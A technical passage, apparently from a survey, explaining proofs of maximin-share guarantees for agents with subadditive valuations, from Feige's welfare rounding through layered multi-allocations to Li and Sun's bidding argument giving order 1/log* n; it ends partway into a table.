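For example, let the goods be the m = 2ᵏ − 1 non-zero strings of k bits. For each such string u, let the ground set G(u) contain the strings that have a 1 in common with u in an odd number of positions. Each good lies in 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the 2ᵏ − 1 ground sets, so putting weight 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ on every ground set gives a fractional cover with total weight less than 2. But covering all the goods with whole ground sets takes k of them, because the strings that k − 1 ground sets miss are the solutions of k − 1 linear equations in k unknowns modulo 2, and these always include a non-zero string.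 With k = 10, the 1,023 goods are together worth 10 to the agent, but less than 2 under any XOS valuation that never exceeds the agent's.

### Too many goods

The number of goods can be far larger than the number of agents. *Improved Maximin Guarantees for Subadditive and Fractionally Subadditive Fair Allocation Problem* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2022) notes that considering nⁿ goods is enough. We fix an MMS partition for each agent and number its bundles from 1 to n. If two goods lie in the same bundle of every agent's partition, we can merge them without changing anyone's share. Each remaining good then has a different list of n bundle numbers, so at most nⁿ goods are left. However, log(nⁿ) is n log n, so the guarantee in terms of n is only of order 1/(n log n).

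Seddighin and Seddighin improved this to order 1/(log n log log n). They began with a method for maximizing total welfare, the sum of the agents' values, instead of approximating valuations.

### Half of the total welfare

Moving from XOS to subadditive valuations weakens the guarantee for total welfare only slightly. Feige's method starts from a fractional allocation, which gives each agent a probability distribution over bundles so that each good is claimed at most once in expectation. He turns this into a real allocation whose expected welfare is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the fractional welfare for XOS valuations, and at least half for subadditive ones.

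The agents' MMS partitions give a suitable fractional allocation. If each agent draws one of her n MMS bundles at random, each good appears in one drawn bundle in expectation, but the drawn bundles may overlap.

A natural way to resolve the overlaps is to hold a separate lottery for each contested good. For an XOS agent, supporting prices guarantee that if she keeps each good with probability at least p, her expected value is at least p times the bundle's original value, even if the losses of different goods are correlated. A subadditive agent can lose much more when the losses are correlated. In the example with bit strings, suppose we choose u at random and leave the agent only the goods in G(u). She keeps each good with probability slightly above 1/2, but what she keeps is always worth 1 instead of k. Feige constructed an instance in which overlaps between the drawn bundles create harmful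 correlations, and the proportion of the fractional welfare that separate lotteries recover tends to zero as m grows.

His solution pairs outcomes. Suppose an agent draws the same bundle S in two outcomes, while the other agents may draw different bundles. If she receives each good of S in at least one of the two outcomes, then the union of the two bundles she receives contains S. By subadditivity, the values of these two bundles sum to at least v(S), so their average is at least v(S)/2.

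To do this for all agents at once, Feige uses a large graph whose vertices are outcomes. Each vertex has n edges, one for each agent, and each edge carries a bundle that its agent draws at both ends. For each good, he keeps only the edges whose bundles contain it. If the graph has no short cycles, these edges almost always form trees near a randomly chosen vertex. He picks a root in each tree, directs every edge away from it, and gives the good at each vertex to the agent whose edge points there. At most one edge points to each vertex, so no two agents receive the good in the same outcome. Every edge points to one of its ends, so its agent gets the good in at least one of the two outcomes.

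### Why an average does not protect every agent

An agent who receives a full MMS bundle half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of half her share. If this is true of all n agents, each outcome could leave about n/2 of them with nothing, but an MMS guarantee requires a single outcome that is good enough for everyone.

A high total does ensure that many agents receive a constant fraction of their share. With shares scaled to 1 and values capped at 1, Feige's result gives an allocation with a total of at least n/2. Seddighin and Seddighin deduce from this that at least a third of the agents receive 1/4 or more. Otherwise, the total would be less than n/3 + (2n/3)(1/4) = n/2.

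The pairing also guarantees each agent at least half her share with probability at least 1/2, because at least one of the two paired outcomes is worth at least half of her MMS bundle. The usual way to show that some outcome satisfies all n agents is the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. It suffices for each agent to fail with probability below 1/n, but the pairing only bounds this probability by 1/2, which is far above 1/n when n is large.

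Even additive agents with identical valuations run into this problem under random assignment. Suppose a million agents share ten million identical goods, each worth a tenth of a share. If we give each good to a random agent, everyone's expected value is a full share. But each agent gets nothing with probability about e⁻¹⁰, so on average about 45 agents get nothing. To bring this probability below 1/n for n agents, the average agent must receive more than ln n goods. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) says that independent random assignment typically causes a loss logarithmic in the number of agents.

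### What a random part of a bundle is worth

If an agent keeps each good of a bundle S independently with probability 1/t, where t is a whole number, then the expected value of what she keeps is at least v(S)/t. This follows from coloring each good independently and uniformly at random with one of t colors. By subadditivity, the values of the t color classes sum to at least v(S), and each class has the same distribution as the part she keeps.

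*Concentration and maximin fair allocations for subadditive valuations* (Feige and Huang, 2025) uses the valuation from the start of this section to show that the bound can fail for other probabilities. If the agent keeps each of 100 goods with probability 0.9, she almost never keeps them all, so her expected value is about 1, which is less than nine tenths of the original value (1.8).

We still can't infer much about a typical outcome from an expected value. When no good is large, the value of a random part usually stays close to its average for additive, submodular and XOS valuations, but not always for subadditive ones. In an example by Feige and Huang, a bundle's value rises by 1 with each good until it reaches M, stays there until the bundle contains half of all the goods, and then rises by 1 with each further good to 2M. Suppose the number of goods is very large compared with M, and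 a random part includes each good independently with probability 1/2. Its value is M about half of the time and 2M almost all the rest of the time, so the average is about 1.5 times the median.

They prove that the gap between the average and median values of the random part can't be much larger. If M is the median and b is the value of the most valuable single good, the average is at most (3/2)M + (11/8)b. The proof uses a theorem of Michel Talagrand about random sets. A random part is worth at most M with probability at least 1/2. Two such parts and a few extra goods are almost always enough to cover a random part, and the probability that more than k extra goods are needed is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. When k extra goods are enough, the random part is worth at most 2M + kb, so very high values are too rare to pull the average far above the median.

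The concentration lemma applies to an agent with a subadditive valuation v who keeps each good of a set S independently with probability at least 1/t. If no single good in S is worth more than 8/(23t) of v(S), she keeps goods worth at least 8/(23t) of v(S) with probability at least 1/2.

Proof. By monotonicity, we can assume that the probability is exactly 1/t. If the claim were false, the median M would be less than 8/(23t) of v(S), and b is at most that much. The expected value would then be less than (3/2 + 11/8) · 8/(23t) · v(S) = v(S)/t, which contradicts the coloring argument. ∎

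The limit on single goods is necessary, because an agent whose value comes from one good loses everything with probability 1 − 1/t. To raise the probability of success from 1/2 to 1 − 1/n, the value has to be spread over many goods. Seddighin and Seddighin (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Beating the Logarithmic Barrier for the Subadditive Maximin Share Problem*. Suppose the agent keeps each good with probability p, and no set of up to a constant times (log n)/p goods is worth more than half of the bundle's value. Then, with probability above 1 − 1/n, the fraction of the value she keeps is at least a constant times p.

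A threshold of this size is natural. If all the value comes from k goods, she loses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, or about e⁻ᵖᵏ when p is small. This probability falls below 1/n only when k exceeds about (ln n)/p.

### Giving each agent log n chances

Seddighin and Seddighin (2022), who did not yet have this stronger lemma, used one that succeeds with constant probability. They gave each agent several bundles, only one of which has to survive the lotteries.

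The first step is to give the agents overlapping collections of goods, so that each agent can split hers into 6 log n parts worth at least 1/8 each and no good goes to more than 168 log n agents. To build these collections, agents are served in groups of n/r, where r = 42 log n. Each agent in a group can combine her n MMS bundles into n/r blocks of r bundles, so there are as many blocks as agents in the group. The welfare argument then gives a third of the group at least a quarter of a block's value. For each of these agents, at least r/7 = 6 log n of the original bundles must contribute 1/8 or more. These agents then leave, and the next group is served from the full set of goods.

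Each good then goes to one of its holders at random. Each part of an agent's collection keeps a value above 1/(4032 log n) with probability at least 0.23, so all her parts fail with probability at most 0.77^(6 log n), which is less than 1/n². The extra factor of log log n arises because their lemma requires smaller goods than this, which the singleton reduction can ensure only if the target is lower.

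Feige and Huang's sharper lemma removes the extra factor and gives a guarantee of 1/(14 log₂ n). Leaving aside rounding to whole numbers, they set t = (56/23) log₂ n, so that 4/(23t) = 1/(14 log₂ n), and proceed as follows:

1. Apply the singleton reduction until no remaining agent values a good at more than 4/(23t).
2. Make t copies of all the remaining goods and run Feige's welfare method on each copy independently. In each copy, an agent receives a bundle worth at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.
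3. For each good, choose one of its allocated copies at random and give the real good to the agent who holds that copy.

If an agent's bundle in some copy is worth at least 1/2, she keeps each of its goods with probability at least 1/t. By the concentration lemma, what she keeps is worth at least 4/(23t) with probability at least 1/2. Each copy therefore satisfies her with probability at least 1/4. This holds even if her earlier copies have failed, because any good she failed to win through them has fewer copies left in its lottery. All t copies fail with probability at most (3/4)ᵗ, which is less than 1/n, so by the union bound some outcome satisfies every agent.

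For 1,000 agents, this guarantees about 1/140 of each share, compared with about 1/184,000 from the constants in Seddighin and Seddighin's 2022 proof. In both proofs, the number of chances has to grow with log n to make failure rare enough, but the additional bundles also increase competition for each good.

Feige and Huang call their algorithm "wasteful" because the proof needs only one of an agent's t bundles to keep enough value. If the agent received only the goods from that bundle, the guarantee would be the same and most goods would be left unallocated. They also show that a better concentration bound alone could not raise the guarantee their analysis proves to 1/(8 log n). Later proofs reached guarantees of order 1/log log n and 1/log* n by satisfying every agent with far fewer copies of each good.

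## Overlapping bundles and how to make them disjoint

The proofs of the logarithmic guarantees place each good in about log n agents' bundles, then use a lottery to choose who keeps it. A better guarantee requires satisfying all agents with less overlap between bundles and losing less value when the overlaps are removed.

A multi-allocation (B₁, …, Bₙ) gives each agent a bundle, but the bundles may overlap. Its multiplicity is the largest number of bundles that contain the same good, and a d-multi-allocation has multiplicity at most d. An ordinary allocation has multiplicity 1. As before, a multi-allocation is ρ-MMS if each agent's bundle is worth at least ρ times her maximin share. The newer proofs have two steps:

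1. Find a multi-allocation that gives every agent a constant fraction of her share and has low multiplicity.
2. Shrink the bundles until they are disjoint, without costing any agent too much.

The first step is trivial if multiplicity is unlimited, because each agent can take one of her own MMS bundles. Adding copies of the contested goods, as in *Exact Maximin Share Fairness via Adjusted Supply*, would then give every agent her full share. With a fixed supply, the second step has to use subadditivity. For example, in the square of four goods where an incomplete row or column is worth nothing, a multi-allocation of multiplicity 2 gives both agents their full shares, but every allocation leaves one of them with 0.

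The target in the first step is half of each share, and no higher target is possible with bounded multiplicity. In the grid of nⁿ goods that limits subadditive agents to half of their shares, an agent gets more than half only if she holds a complete slice. Any n slices in n different directions have a good in common, so if every agent gets more than half, all n bundles contain that good.

### Serving the agents in layers

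A layer is a partial allocation whose bundles are disjoint. In the first layer, we give valuable bundles to some agents, record those bundles and remove these agents. Then we put all the goods back and give bundles to some of the remaining agents in a second layer, and so on. Each good is in at most one bundle per layer, so its multiplicity is at most the number of layers.

By the earlier welfare argument, each layer serves at least a third of the remaining agents, so about log n layers are enough. In 2025, Seddighin and Seddighin found two ways to improve on this. Both rely on the goods returning after every layer while the served agents do not, so in the late layers only a few agents compete, but each still has n disjoint MMS bundles.

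The first method gives each agent in a late layer several disjoint bundles, then keeps one at random. A given good is then unlikely to remain in many late layers, so the multiplicity falls to order √(log m). This is an improvement if the number of goods m is a fixed power of n, but not if m is close to nⁿ.

The second method works for any number of goods. It serves a larger fraction of the agents in each successive layer.

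The partial-allocation lemma applies when u ≤ n agents have subadditive valuations and each has n disjoint bundles worth at least 1 to her. Let k = ⌊n/u⌋. Then one layer can give at least a fraction k/(k + 1) of the u agents a bundle that each values at 1/2 or more.

At most u/(k + 1) agents remain after this layer, so the ratio n/u grows by a factor of at least k + 1. If it starts a layer at r or more, for a whole number r, it ends the layer at r(r + 1) or more. The ratio therefore runs through at least the values 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With a million agents, five layers are enough:

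| Layer | Unserved agents before | k | Unserved agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | at most 500,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 2 | at most 166,666 |
| 3 | 166,666 | 6 | at most 23,809 |
| 4 | 23,809 | 42 | at most 553 |
| 5 | 553 | 1,808 | 0 |

Serving only a third of the agents in each layer could take more than 30 layers. In general, each layer after the first raises the ratio to at least its square, so the ratio is at least 2^(2^(i−2)) at the start of layer i ≥ 2. It cannot exceed n while any agent remains, so serving everyone takes at most log log n + 2 layers.

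### Why one layer serves so many agents

The proof of the lemma extends Feige's 2007 method for total welfare, which uses each draw in two paired outcomes. Seddighin and Seddighin use each draw in k + 1 outcomes, and the agent misses each good in at most one of them.

1. Build a large graph with two kinds of points, outcomes and draws. Each draw belongs to one agent and has lines to k + 1 outcomes. Each outcome has lines to u draws, one for each agent. For every draw, choose one of its agent's n bundles at random.
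2. Fix a good g and keep only the draws whose bundles contain g. Start at any outcome and follow the lines. Each draw we reach leads to k further outcomes, and each of those has, on average, at most (u − 1)/n other draws that contain g. Since k(u − 1)/n is less than 1, the search usually ends quickly. If the graph has no short cycles, the part we have explored is then almost always a tree.
3. Choose an outcome in each tree as its root. Every draw now has one outcome directly above it and k outcomes directly below it. In each outcome, give g to the agent whose draw is directly above. Each outcome has at most one such draw, so no two agents get g in the same outcome. Each draw's agent misses g only in the one outcome above her draw.
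4. Repeat this for every good. Any two of the k + 1 bundles that an agent receives from the same draw now contain her whole original bundle between them. By subadditivity, they cannot both be worth less than 1/2, so at most one of the k + 1 bundles is.
5. In a random outcome, each agent therefore gets at least 1/2 with probability at least k/(k + 1), apart from an error that we can make as small as we like. Some outcome serves at least this fraction of the agents.

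For example, suppose k = 2 and an agent draws {a, b, c}. Across the three outcomes, she might receive {b, c}, {a, c} and {a, b}, or nothing once and the whole bundle twice. In both cases, at least two of the three outcomes give her at least half the value of the original bundle.

For step 3, Seddighin and Seddighin use Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching each member of one group to a different member of another. Choosing a root has the same effect.

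They also show how to build a graph without short cycles. They start with k + 1 outcomes and one draw per agent, and connect every outcome to every draw with a line. They number the lines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then make many copies of every outcome and draw. A line numbered x connects copy i of its outcome to copy i + x of its draw, with the copy numbers wrapping around at the end. Going once around an old cycle adds and subtracts different powers of two, which never cancel, so the path ends at a different copy from where it began. The shortest cycle in the new graph is therefore longer than in the old one, and repeating the construction makes it as long as necessary.

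The lemma bounds only the average number of agents who miss out, which would not be enough for a single allocation. With layers, an agent who misses out can try again against far fewer competitors.

### Two groups of agents

Seddighin and Seddighin also devised their own method for the second step. When the multiplicity is d, they call an agent easily satisfiable if at least half of her bundle's value lies in a set of at most 80d(log n + 1) goods. They treat these agents differently from the others.

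For each easily satisfiable agent, they price the goods in this small set so that the total price of any subset is at most its value to her. The covering argument behind the 1/log m guarantee also shows that the prices can sum to at least the set's value divided by a multiple of the logarithm of its size. Here that logarithm is of order log d + log log n.

They then sort each agent's goods from highest to lowest price and cut the list into blocks of d goods. Each good lies in at most d blocks, at most one for each agent who holds it, so by Hall's theorem every block can receive a different good from among its own. The good chosen from one block has at least as high a price as every good in the next, so each agent keeps about 1/d of the total price, minus at most the price of one good.

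For the other agents, no small set of goods holds half of the value. Each contested good goes to a random agent among those in this group who hold it. The concentration result for values spread over many goods ensures that, with positive probability, all of these agents keep a fraction of order 1/d of the value.

A good may still have two holders, one from each group. To resolve this, each easily satisfiable agent pairs up her goods in order of price and keeps at least one good from each pair, which preserves about half of her total price. If both goods in a pair also belong to other agents, there are two cases:

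- If they belong to two different agents, a coin flip decides which good the easily satisfiable agent keeps.
- If they belong to the same agent, that agent chooses one good from each such pair and gives up the other. Her best selection is worth at least as much to her as the opposite selection, so by subadditivity she keeps at least half of her value.

The whole procedure loses a factor of order d(log d + log log n). With d of order log log n, the guarantee is of order 1/(log log n)². One factor of log log n comes from the overlap and the other from the prices.

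This was the first guarantee for subadditive agents to fall more slowly than 1/log n, but its constants are poor. For a million agents and five layers, it guarantees about 1/717,000 of each agent's maximin share, while Feige and Huang's formula gives about 1/279.

### Feige's rounding theorem

Feige (2025), in *From multi-allocations to allocations, with subadditive valuations*, removed the factor that comes from the prices. Li and Sun use his theorem in the following form. Let D ≥ 2 be a power of two, let (B₁, …, Bₙ) be a D-multi-allocation for subadditive agents, and let δᵢ be agent i's value for the best single good in Bᵢ. Then there are disjoint bundles Aᵢ ⊆ Bᵢ such that, for every agent i,

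vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Bᵢ)/D − ((D − 1)/D)·δᵢ.

No method can avoid the factor D. If D agents hold the same bundle of many tiny identical goods with additive values, at least one of them gets at most 1/D of the bundle. Some loss from large goods is also unavoidable, because if D agents hold the same bundle and it contains a single good, all but one of them get nothing.

The case D = 2 follows from a game in which two players take turns picking one good from a set S until none are left. If the first player's valuation v is subadditive, she can always collect goods worth at least v(S)/2.

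Proof. Suppose she cannot. The game is finite and involves no chance, so the second player must have a strategy that always keeps her below v(S)/2. By subadditivity, the second player's own goods are then always worth more than v(S)/2 under v. But the first player can use this strategy herself. She begins by taking any good, then responds to her opponent's picks as the second player would, as if her extra good were still available. Whenever the strategy calls for a good she already has, she takes any other good instead. She ends up with at least the goods that the strategy would have given her, worth more than v(S)/2, which is a contradiction. ∎

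In a 2-multi-allocation, each contested good lies in the bundles of exactly two agents, so we can use the picking order from the model of Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis, with agents picking only from their own bundles. After an agent picks a good, the turn passes to the other agent who wants it.

Whenever agent i loses a good from Bᵢ, she has the next pick, so she never suffers two losses in a row while she still has goods to pick. If she picks before her first loss, she is the first player in the game on Bᵢ and can secure vᵢ(Bᵢ)/2. Otherwise she loses one good, worth at most δᵢ, and is then the first player on the rest of her bundle, which is worth at least vᵢ(Bᵢ) − δᵢ. Extra turns cannot hurt her, since she can take any good and continue as if it were still available. Every agent can follow such a strategy at the same time, so

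vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (vᵢ(Bᵢ) − δᵢ)/2,

which is the formula for D = 2.

For larger powers of two, we repeat this step, halving the multiplicity each round. Suppose a good lies in up to four bundles. We split its holders into two pairs and treat the good as two separate copies, one for each pair. The picking order then assigns each copy to one agent, so at most two agents still hold the good, and a second round leaves only one.

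If an agent's bundle is worth x before a round, it is worth at least (x − δᵢ)/2 afterward. Adding δᵢ gives (x + δᵢ)/2, so each round at worst halves the sum of the bundle's value and δᵢ. The best single good in a smaller bundle is worth no more than δᵢ, so the same δᵢ works throughout. It takes log₂ D rounds to reach multiplicity 1, and the final bundle satisfies

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (vᵢ(Bᵢ) + δᵢ)/D − δᵢ = vᵢ(Bᵢ)/D − ((D − 1)/D)·δᵢ.

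For example, with D = 4, an agent whose bundle is worth 1 and contains no good worth more than 0.1 has a bundle worth at least 0.45 after the first round and at least 0.175 after the second. The formula gives the same value, 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175.

### The guarantee of order 1/log log n

Suppose every instance has a D-multi-allocation that gives each agent at least a fraction ρ of her share. To reach a target α, we first apply the singleton reduction, so that every remaining share is 1 after scaling and every good is worth less than α. Feige's theorem then gives each agent at least (ρ + α)/D − α. This is at least α if

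α ≤ ρ/(2D − 1).

The layers give ρ = 1/2, so the guarantee is 1/(4D − 2), where D is the smallest power of two that is at least the number of layers. There are at most log log n + 2 layers, and D is less than twice the number of layers, so the guarantee is more than 1/(8(log log n + 2)), which is of order 1/log log n.

Because the number of layers grows so slowly, a few values of D cover any group that could arise in practice:

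| Number of agents | Layers needed | D | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | at most 2 | 2 | 1/6 |
| up to 1,805 | at most 4 | 4 | 1/14 |
| up to about 10⁵² | at most 8 | 8 | 1/30 |

For up to four agents, the cuts of Christodoulou and colleagues give 1/2, which is much better than 1/30. For a million agents, 1/30 is more than nine times the fraction from Feige and Huang's formula.

In late September 2026, Feige's *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (2026) still listed order 1/log log n as the best guarantee for subadditive agents. Feige also showed that a lottery can preserve this guarantee in every outcome while giving each agent an expected value of at least a fraction of order 1/log log n of a second benchmark. This benchmark is the highest average value that an agent can give her bundles when she divides the goods into n. It is at least her maximin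 share and can be far larger, for example when there are fewer goods than agents. In the lottery, agents in random order may first take a single very valuable good and leave, and the original method then divides the remaining goods among the other agents.

### An equivalent form of the open question

Rounding a multiplicity d up to a power of two gives D < 2d. If ρ-MMS d-multi-allocations always exist, then ρ/(4d)-MMS allocations always exist too, as Feige states. The converse is immediate, because an α-MMS allocation is a multi-allocation of multiplicity 1. The constant-factor question for subadditive valuations is therefore equivalent to the following one:

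Are there constants ρ > 0 and d such that every instance with subadditive agents has a ρ-MMS d-multi-allocation?

Neither constant may depend on the number of agents or goods. A proof can now let several agents use the same good, as long as their number stays bounded. A counterexample for disjoint bundles is no longer enough for a refutation, which needs, for every d and every ρ > 0, an instance in which every allocation that gives each good to at most d agents leaves some agent with less than ρ times her share.

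The instances behind the impossibility bound of 1/2 do not come close to this. In the circle of 2n goods, the first n − 1 agents can take different pairs from one division of the circle, and the last agent can take any pair from the shifted division. Everyone then gets her full share, and no good lies in more than two bundles. In the grid of nⁿ goods, a single good is worth half an agent's share, so one layer is enough to give everyone half.

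Multiplicity can also be low when the number of layers is large. Suppose every two agents' bundles share exactly one good, and it is a different good for each pair of agents. The multiplicity is 2, but no two bundles fit in the same layer, so they need n layers. Feige's theorem still applies, with a loss of a factor of 2 and a further loss from the largest good. So far, however, the best general bounds on multiplicity have come from counting layers, including the bound of 1 + log* n that Li and Sun obtained by having agents bid for goods.

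## Bidding for bundles and the 1/log* n guarantee

The multiplicity in the layered construction depends on how many agents each layer leaves unserved. If u of the n agents are still unserved, the partial-allocation lemma of Seddighin and Seddighin guarantees that at most u²/n remain unserved after the next layer. Li and Sun, who developed their proofs with AI tools such as GPT 6, lower this bound to u · 2^(−n/(12u)) when n/u is large enough.

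In this construction, the agents bid for goods but pay nothing. The bids only determine who gets which good. Each agent has a limited budget, so she cannot bid high on everything.

### One agent, one bundle and one rival

Suppose an agent with a subadditive valuation v and a rival both bid on the goods in a bundle P. The agent wins each good on which her bid is strictly higher, and the rival's bids total at most half the agent's budget. The agent hopes to win goods worth at least v(P)/2.

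For an XOS agent this is easy, because she can bid in proportion to the supporting prices of P. The rival can match her bids only on a set of goods T whose prices sum to at most half of the total. The goods she keeps are then worth at least v(P)/2.

Without supporting prices, every fixed bid can fail. In the earlier example, the 1,023 strings of ten bits are worth 10 together, but each ground set G(u) is worth only 1. Every good lies outside 511 of the 1,023 ground sets, so the agent's bids on the goods outside G(u), averaged over all u, total slightly less than half her budget. A rival who knows her bids can therefore find a u for which he can afford to match all her bids outside G(u). She is then left with goods from G(u), worth at most 1.

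She can avoid this by bidding at random. Given five strings, none of which is a sum of others modulo 2, exactly 31 strings can be formed by adding some of them modulo 2. Covering these 31 goods takes five ground sets, so they are worth 5, half of the total. She picks such a set of 31 goods at random and divides her budget equally among them. Each good has a 31/1,023 = 1/33 chance of being in the set, so the rival's bids on the set total at most 1/66 of her budget on average. Matching even one of her bids takes 1/31 of her budget. The probability that his bids on the set total that much is at most 31/66, so she wins all 31 goods more than half of the time.

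Li and Sun prove that a random bid of this quality exists for every subadditive valuation.

For any subadditive v and any B > 0, the one-bundle bidding lemma gives a random way to bid on the goods in P that never spends more than B in total. Against any fixed rival bids that total at most B/2, an agent bidding this way wins goods worth at least v(P)/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Proof. Let s be the number of goods in P, and divide the budget into 2s equal chips.

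1. Consider a game in which two players each place at most s chips on the goods. A player captures a good if she has at least as many chips on it as her opponent, so both players capture it when they tie. A player succeeds if the goods she captures are worth at least v(P)/2.
2. At least one player captures each good. By subadditivity, the values of the two captured sets sum to at least v(P), so at least one player succeeds.
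3. Suppose the opponent chooses his placement at random, according to any probabilities he likes. If the agent independently uses the same probabilities, the two players have equal chances of success. These chances sum to at least 1, so hers is at least 1/2. Some fixed placement must do at least as well against this opponent.
4. The agent therefore has a good reply to every random strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, she also has a single random strategy that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 against every placement.
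5. In the original problem, she draws a placement from this strategy and adds one chip to every good. This uses at most 2s chips, which is her whole budget. If we round the rival's bids down to whole chips, he has at most s chips. Wherever her original placement at least matched his rounded bid, the extra chip puts her strictly above his actual bid. She therefore wins everything she would have captured in the game. ∎

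The rival may know her random strategy, but he must choose his bids without seeing which bids she draws.

### Where the game comes from

The game comes from budget-feasible mechanism design, which studies how a buyer with a fixed budget should buy items from sellers whose costs are private. In *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025), the buyer draws random take-it-or-leave-it prices that sum to at most her budget, and a seller accepts if the price covers his cost. The prices correspond to the agent's bids, and the costs correspond to the rival's bids.

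The same symmetry argument shows that the buyer can get at least half the value of a set in expectation, for any costs that also fit within her budget. When the two budgets are equal, she needs random prices even if her valuation is additive, because a rival facing fixed bids can give up one good and use the money he saves to slightly outbid her on all the others.

Neogi and colleagues trace the argument to earlier work, which contained it implicitly and showed only that a constant-factor mechanism exists. Neogi (2024), again with Pashkovich and Swamy, gave the first explicit constant-factor mechanism for subadditive valuations. The game generalizes Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel studied. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it.

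Li and Sun change the buyer's goal from a high expected value to a high probability of winning half of v(P). An expected value of v(P)/2 would only ensure that the agent wins a quarter of v(P) with probability at least 1/3. That would be enough for the next step but would give a worse constant.

### Many trials with one budget

Suppose u ≥ 2 agents remain unserved. Each has a budget of 1 and still has n disjoint MMS bundles, each worth at least 1 to her. We choose a number of trials, ℓ.

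1. Each agent divides her budget equally among ℓ trials. In each trial, she picks one of her n bundles at random and draws bids for it from the one-bundle lemma, with a budget of 1/ℓ.
2. For each good, she adds up her bids from all the trials.
3. Each good goes to the agent with the highest total bid on it. If there is a tie, the good stays unassigned.

Amplification theorem. If 2ℓ(u − 1) ≤ n, the probability that a given agent receives a bundle worth less than 1/2 is at most

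(1/2 + ℓ(u − 1)/n)^ℓ.

Proof. Consider one agent and fix the final bids of all the others. For each good, only the highest of these bids matters. Since each of the other u − 1 agents bids at most 1 in total, these highest bids sum to at most u − 1.

Call one of her bundles crowded if the highest rival bids on its goods total more than 1/(2ℓ). Her bundles are disjoint, so at most 2ℓ(u − 1) of them can be crowded. If a trial picks a bundle that is not crowded, the rival bids on it total at most half of the trial's budget. By the one-bundle lemma, the trial then succeeds with probability at least 1/2, where success means that its bids alone would win goods worth at least 1/2. Each trial therefore succeeds with probability at least

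(1/2)(1 − 2ℓ(u − 1)/n) = 1/2 − ℓ(u − 1)/n.

She needs only one success, because her other trials can only raise her bids on the goods that the successful trial would win. The trials use independent random draws, and the other agents' bids do not depend on them. The probability that all ℓ trials fail is therefore at most the product of their failure probabilities, which gives the bound. ∎

If ℓ satisfies the stronger condition 4ℓ(u − 1) ≤ n, the bound is at most (3/4)^ℓ. The expected number of agents who miss out is then at most u(3/4)^ℓ, so there is an outcome in which at most that many miss out. Li and Sun use that outcome as the next layer.

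For example, suppose 2,000 of a million agents are still unserved. Each can make 125 trials with a budget of 1/125. The highest rival bids total at most 1,999, and a bundle is crowded if its share exceeds 1/250, so at most 499,750 of an agent's million bundles are crowded. Each trial succeeds with probability slightly above 1/4, and all 125 fail with probability less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The expected number of agents left unserved is far below 1, so some outcome serves all 2,000, whereas the older lemma could leave three of them unserved.

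Adding trials does not always help, because each trial then has a smaller budget and more bundles count as crowded. With about n/(4u) trials, roughly half of an agent's bundles may be crowded, but her chance of failure still falls exponentially in n/u.

### Copying the rivals' bids

*Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* also uses bidding to prove the older partial-allocation lemma, but with a different strategy. An agent bids for one random MMS bundle and simulates k = ⌊n/u⌋ independent rounds of her rivals' bids. On every good in her bundle, she bids 1 more than the highest simulated bid.

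The rivals' actual bids can be treated as one more round drawn from the same distribution as the k simulated rounds. The agent can lose a good only if the actual round has a strictly higher bid on it than every simulated round. For each of the k + 1 rounds, consider the set of goods in her bundle that receive their strictly highest bid in that round. These sets are disjoint, so if we remove each set separately from the full bundle, any two of the remainders together cover the bundle. As in the earlier proof, at most one remainder is then worth less than half the bundle's value. Each round is equally likely to be the actual one, so the agent gets less than half the bundle's value with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

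This technique, called mirroring, had already appeared in work on auctions with subadditive bidders. Each agent's bids depend on the distribution of everyone else's, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that all the agents can follow such strategies at once. In Li and Sun's proof, an agent's strategy works against any rival bids within the limit, which avoids this circularity. She can also repeat the strategy on different bundles, so her chance of failure falls exponentially instead of in proportion to u/n.

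### From exponential progress to log* n layers

The amplification theorem cannot start the construction, because it allows no trials when u is close to n. Li and Sun therefore use the older lemma for the first three layers, which leave at most n/2, n/6 and n/42 agents unserved. After that, they set ℓ = ⌊n/(4(u − 1))⌋. If only one agent remains, she takes one of her MMS bundles.

Since n/u is now at least 42, rounding down costs little, and ℓ is at least 5n/(24u). Also, log₂(4/3) is greater than 2/5, so (3/4)^ℓ ≤ 2^(−2ℓ/5) ≤ 2^(−n/(12u)). If u′ agents remain after the next layer, then

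u′ ≤ u · 2^(−n/(12u)).

This recurrence is easier to follow in terms of z = n/(12u), which grows as u shrinks. As long as somebody is left, the next value z′ satisfies

z′ ≥ z · 2^z.

After three layers, z is at least 42/12 = 3.5. If anyone remains after the fourth layer, z is more than 3 · 2³ = 24. After the fifth layer, z is more than 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and after the sixth it is more than 2^65,536.

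We can compare these values with the tower numbers, defined by E₀ = 1 and Eᵣ₊₁ = 2^Eᵣ. The first few are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and log* n is the smallest r for which Eᵣ is at least n. If any agent remains after layer j, where j ≥ 4, z is at least Eⱼ₋₁.

Suppose n > 4 and some agent is still unserved after 1 + log* n layers. Then z is at least n. But z = n/(12u) is at most n/12 when at least one agent remains, a contradiction. For n ≤ 4, the first two layers serve everyone. Hence 1 + log* n layers are always enough.

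Li and Sun also show how to start with bidding alone. They let groups of slightly more than n/4 agents bid, with one trial each, until at most n/4 agents remain unserved, which takes at most twelve layers. All the unserved agents then bid in up to nine more one-trial layers, which leaves fewer than n/42 unserved. The total is at most 19 + log* n layers, so using the older lemma improves only the additive constant.

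### The guarantee for different numbers of agents

Each agent now has a bundle worth at least half her share, and no good lies in more than 1 + log* n bundles. As before, Feige's rounding theorem gives a guarantee of 1/(4D − 2), where D is now the smallest power of two that is at least 1 + log* n. Since D is less than 2(1 + log* n), we get

α(n) = 1/(4D − 2) > 1/(8(1 + log* n)).

| Number of agents | log* n | Layers allowed | D | α(n) |
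|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/6 |
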